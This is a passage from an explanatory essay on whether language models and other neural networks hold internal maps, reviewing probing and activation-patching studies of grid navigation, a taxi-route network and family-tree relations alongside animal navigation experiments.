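The researchers in 2024 correctly found the network unreliable but wrongly inferred that its map was incoherent. That inference still looks reasonable for the network trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could decode only 12.7 per cent of that network's intersections to the same standard, and the network never succeeded in their detour test.

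They also found that a probe could read each intersection's latitude and longitude from the network almost perfectly, but they did not show that the network uses these coordinates. It may need only information about which streets connect and which way the destination lies.

### A language model on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a decoded map to judge whether an agent was acting on a goal. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that OpenAI has released for download, so anyone can inspect its internal activity. It had to move through square grids, 7 to 15 cells wide, to a marked cell. Before every move, it received the whole grid as text, with one symbol per cell.

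The model chose the best move less often as the grids grew and walls filled more of the space. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no detectable difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. It also picked up a key in 17 per cent of trials that had no door, perhaps because keys usually matter in the games described in its training data.

Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activity just before it began to write out its reasoning. They trained a probe to predict, from this activity and a cell's coordinates, whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. They then applied the probe to every cell to obtain a map of the grid.

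A small neural network used as a probe identified about 70 per cent of cells correctly, and 75.7 per cent on grids 11 cells wide. A linear probe identified only 39.1 per cent on those grids. The gap may mean that the model stores the grid in a complicated form, but the neural network probe could also compute part of the grid itself.

The decoded maps were blurred. The probe found the goal's cell between 83 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the size of the grid, but usually labelled several cells around it as the goal too. The cell it rated most likely to be the goal was, on average, less than two cells from the actual goal, even on the largest grids. The probe was worse at finding walls.

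After the model had written out its reasoning, the accuracy of the map fell from about 75 to 60 per cent. Another probe, trained to predict the model's moves, improved from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent accuracy on the next move. By then the model had probably chosen its move and needed the grid less.

### Whether the decoded map explains the moves

Suppose the goal is two cells to the right of the agent, but the decoded map shows it two cells above. Moving up is a mistake on the true grid but a good move on the decoded map.

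Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on both the true grid and the map decoded from the model. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were among the best on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, an average of 57.9 per cent were among the best on the decoded map. The researchers take this as evidence that many of the model's failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The results varied greatly with wall density.

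| Density of walls | Moves that were best on the true grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open) | 100% | 94.6% | No mistakes |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The 57.9 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because a wrong map can make a mistaken move look right by chance. On a nearly open grid, moving up is a good move for almost any goal above the agent. If the agent is in the middle, a map that puts the goal in a random place will make an upward move look right a little under half the time. The 88.4 per cent is well above this, though it is based on few mistakes. In a maze without loops, only one move from each cell is best, so fewer mistakes should look right by chance.

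The true grid also predicted the moves better than the decoded map did. About 87 per cent of moves were best on the true grid, compared with 82.5 per cent on the decoded map. If the model were acting on exactly the decoded map, that map should have predicted the moves better. Of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map, 86.6 per cent were right on the true grid when the grids were smallest, and 61.1 per cent when they were largest.

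Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing a single cell for the agent and another for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several likely cells for each, the decoded maps accounted for more of the moves than the true grid did. Their suggestion is plausible because the maps were blurred, but allowing more cells also makes the test easier to pass. If a move counts as right when it suits any of ten candidate positions, adding candidates can raise the score but never lower it.

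The patching experiments should have settled whether the model uses the map. The researchers took pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and for which the model correctly chose different moves. They copied the model's activity on one grid into its processing of the other. Copying a single layer, one stage of the network's processing, never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers together did change it, but according to the paper's main text, only when the researchers copied activity at the symbols of the printed grid or just before the answer. In a control where the move should have stayed the same, it did in all 144 attempts.

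We can't learn much about the decoded map from either successful edit. Replacing all the activity at the grid's symbols is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, and replacing it just before the answer may only replace a decision the model has already made. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal link. The decoded map is therefore stronger evidence of what information the model has than of what information it acts on.

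### A map printed in the prompt

GPT-OSS-20B received a complete map as text, with the agent and the goal marked on it, and could refer back to it throughout its reasoning. The decoded map may therefore be a copy of this external map, made while reading, and the model may have kept using the original.

A copy can still be an internal map, as it is for a walker who has memorized her paper map and put it away. But if she keeps the map open, her route doesn't show whether she is using her memory of it. The patching experiment edits the model's activity so that the inner copy should show the goal in a different place from the printed grid. When one layer was edited, the model always followed the printed grid. But the unedited layers still agreed with the grid, so this doesn't prove that the inner copy had no role.

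Hiding part of the grid would make a better test if the model could cope with it. Arghal and colleagues tried this by hiding cells until the agent came near them. The model walked into walls, retraced its steps and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more powerful model from late 2025, also backtracked needlessly and went to known dead ends. Cells stayed visible once the agent had seen them, so memory failure alone doesn't explain these mistakes. The researchers noticed that the models' reasoning was almost entirely about the next step and hardly ever about earlier ones.

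The taxi network and the blind agents are easier cases because neither had a map in its input, so whatever a probe reads in them cannot be a copy of one. The taxi network had learned Manhattan during training, and the blind agents had to discover each house by moving through it.

According to *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), replacing activity in the middle layers of a language model as it followed written spatial instructions shifted its answers towards a different path. Removing the most important spatial patterns reduced accuracy by 29 per cent on orientation tasks and 14.5 per cent on following the instructions, while removing other patterns had almost no effect.

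Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, studied family trees and other relations instead of routes. In a typical test, the researchers gave a model a text in which Alice has a daughter, Beth, and Beth has a daughter, Carol. They replaced the model's activity at Beth's name with activity from a second text, in which Eve was the daughter of Daisy. The model then treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. It had evidently stored the family's structure separately from the names, so a new name could take Beth's place.

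Further edits suggested that the models mostly store individual links, such as "Alice to Beth", and combine them when a question requires it. They do not usually give each person a position in a single coordinate system. Qin and colleagues could make a model name Daisy as Beth's mother while it still named Beth as Alice's daughter, although no family tree fits both answers. On a drawn map, by contrast, moving one place changes its relation to another in both directions. These models have something closer to robot B's list of which aisles join, with separate entries for each direction.

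### Experiments that are impossible on a rat

These tests rely on the same reasoning as the animal experiments. Vafa's detours, like Tolman's blocked path, force a navigator off its usual route to see what else it knows. Both are open to the same objection, that a navigator can have a good map and still fail the test.

Experimenters can control more with artificial agents than with animals. Wijmans and colleagues could rule out two of Bennett's alternatives to a map. They knew everything their agents had experienced, so no unrecorded earlier journey could explain a shortcut, and the agents were blind, so they could not recognise landmarks. Wijmans and colleagues did not rule out path integration, but they gave its result to every agent, so it could not explain any difference between memories.

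A researcher can also run a network twice from exactly the same state and change only one number, whereas a rat tested a second time remembers the first test. Researchers routinely copy memory from one network to another and record every unit at once, but nobody can do this with rats' brains. Researchers also can't raise the same rat again on different journeys, while Beckmann and colleagues could compare networks trained on shortest routes with networks trained on random walks.

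Of the animal experiments, the one in which sleeping mice learned to value the place that one cell represented comes closest to editing a map. But the experimenters had to wait for the cell to fire and could not make it represent a different place, whereas the teleportation edits changed the taxi's represented position.

Researchers with full access to a network still have to decide what to look for. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes rats that held down a lever to change the pitch of a sound and let go when the pitch reached a target. Some of the cells that respond to places when a rat walks around also responded to particular pitches. An experimenter who had recorded these cells only in a maze would have called them place cells and missed their response to pitch. Similarly, a probe trained only to find positions outputs a position whatever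 else the network's activity may represent.
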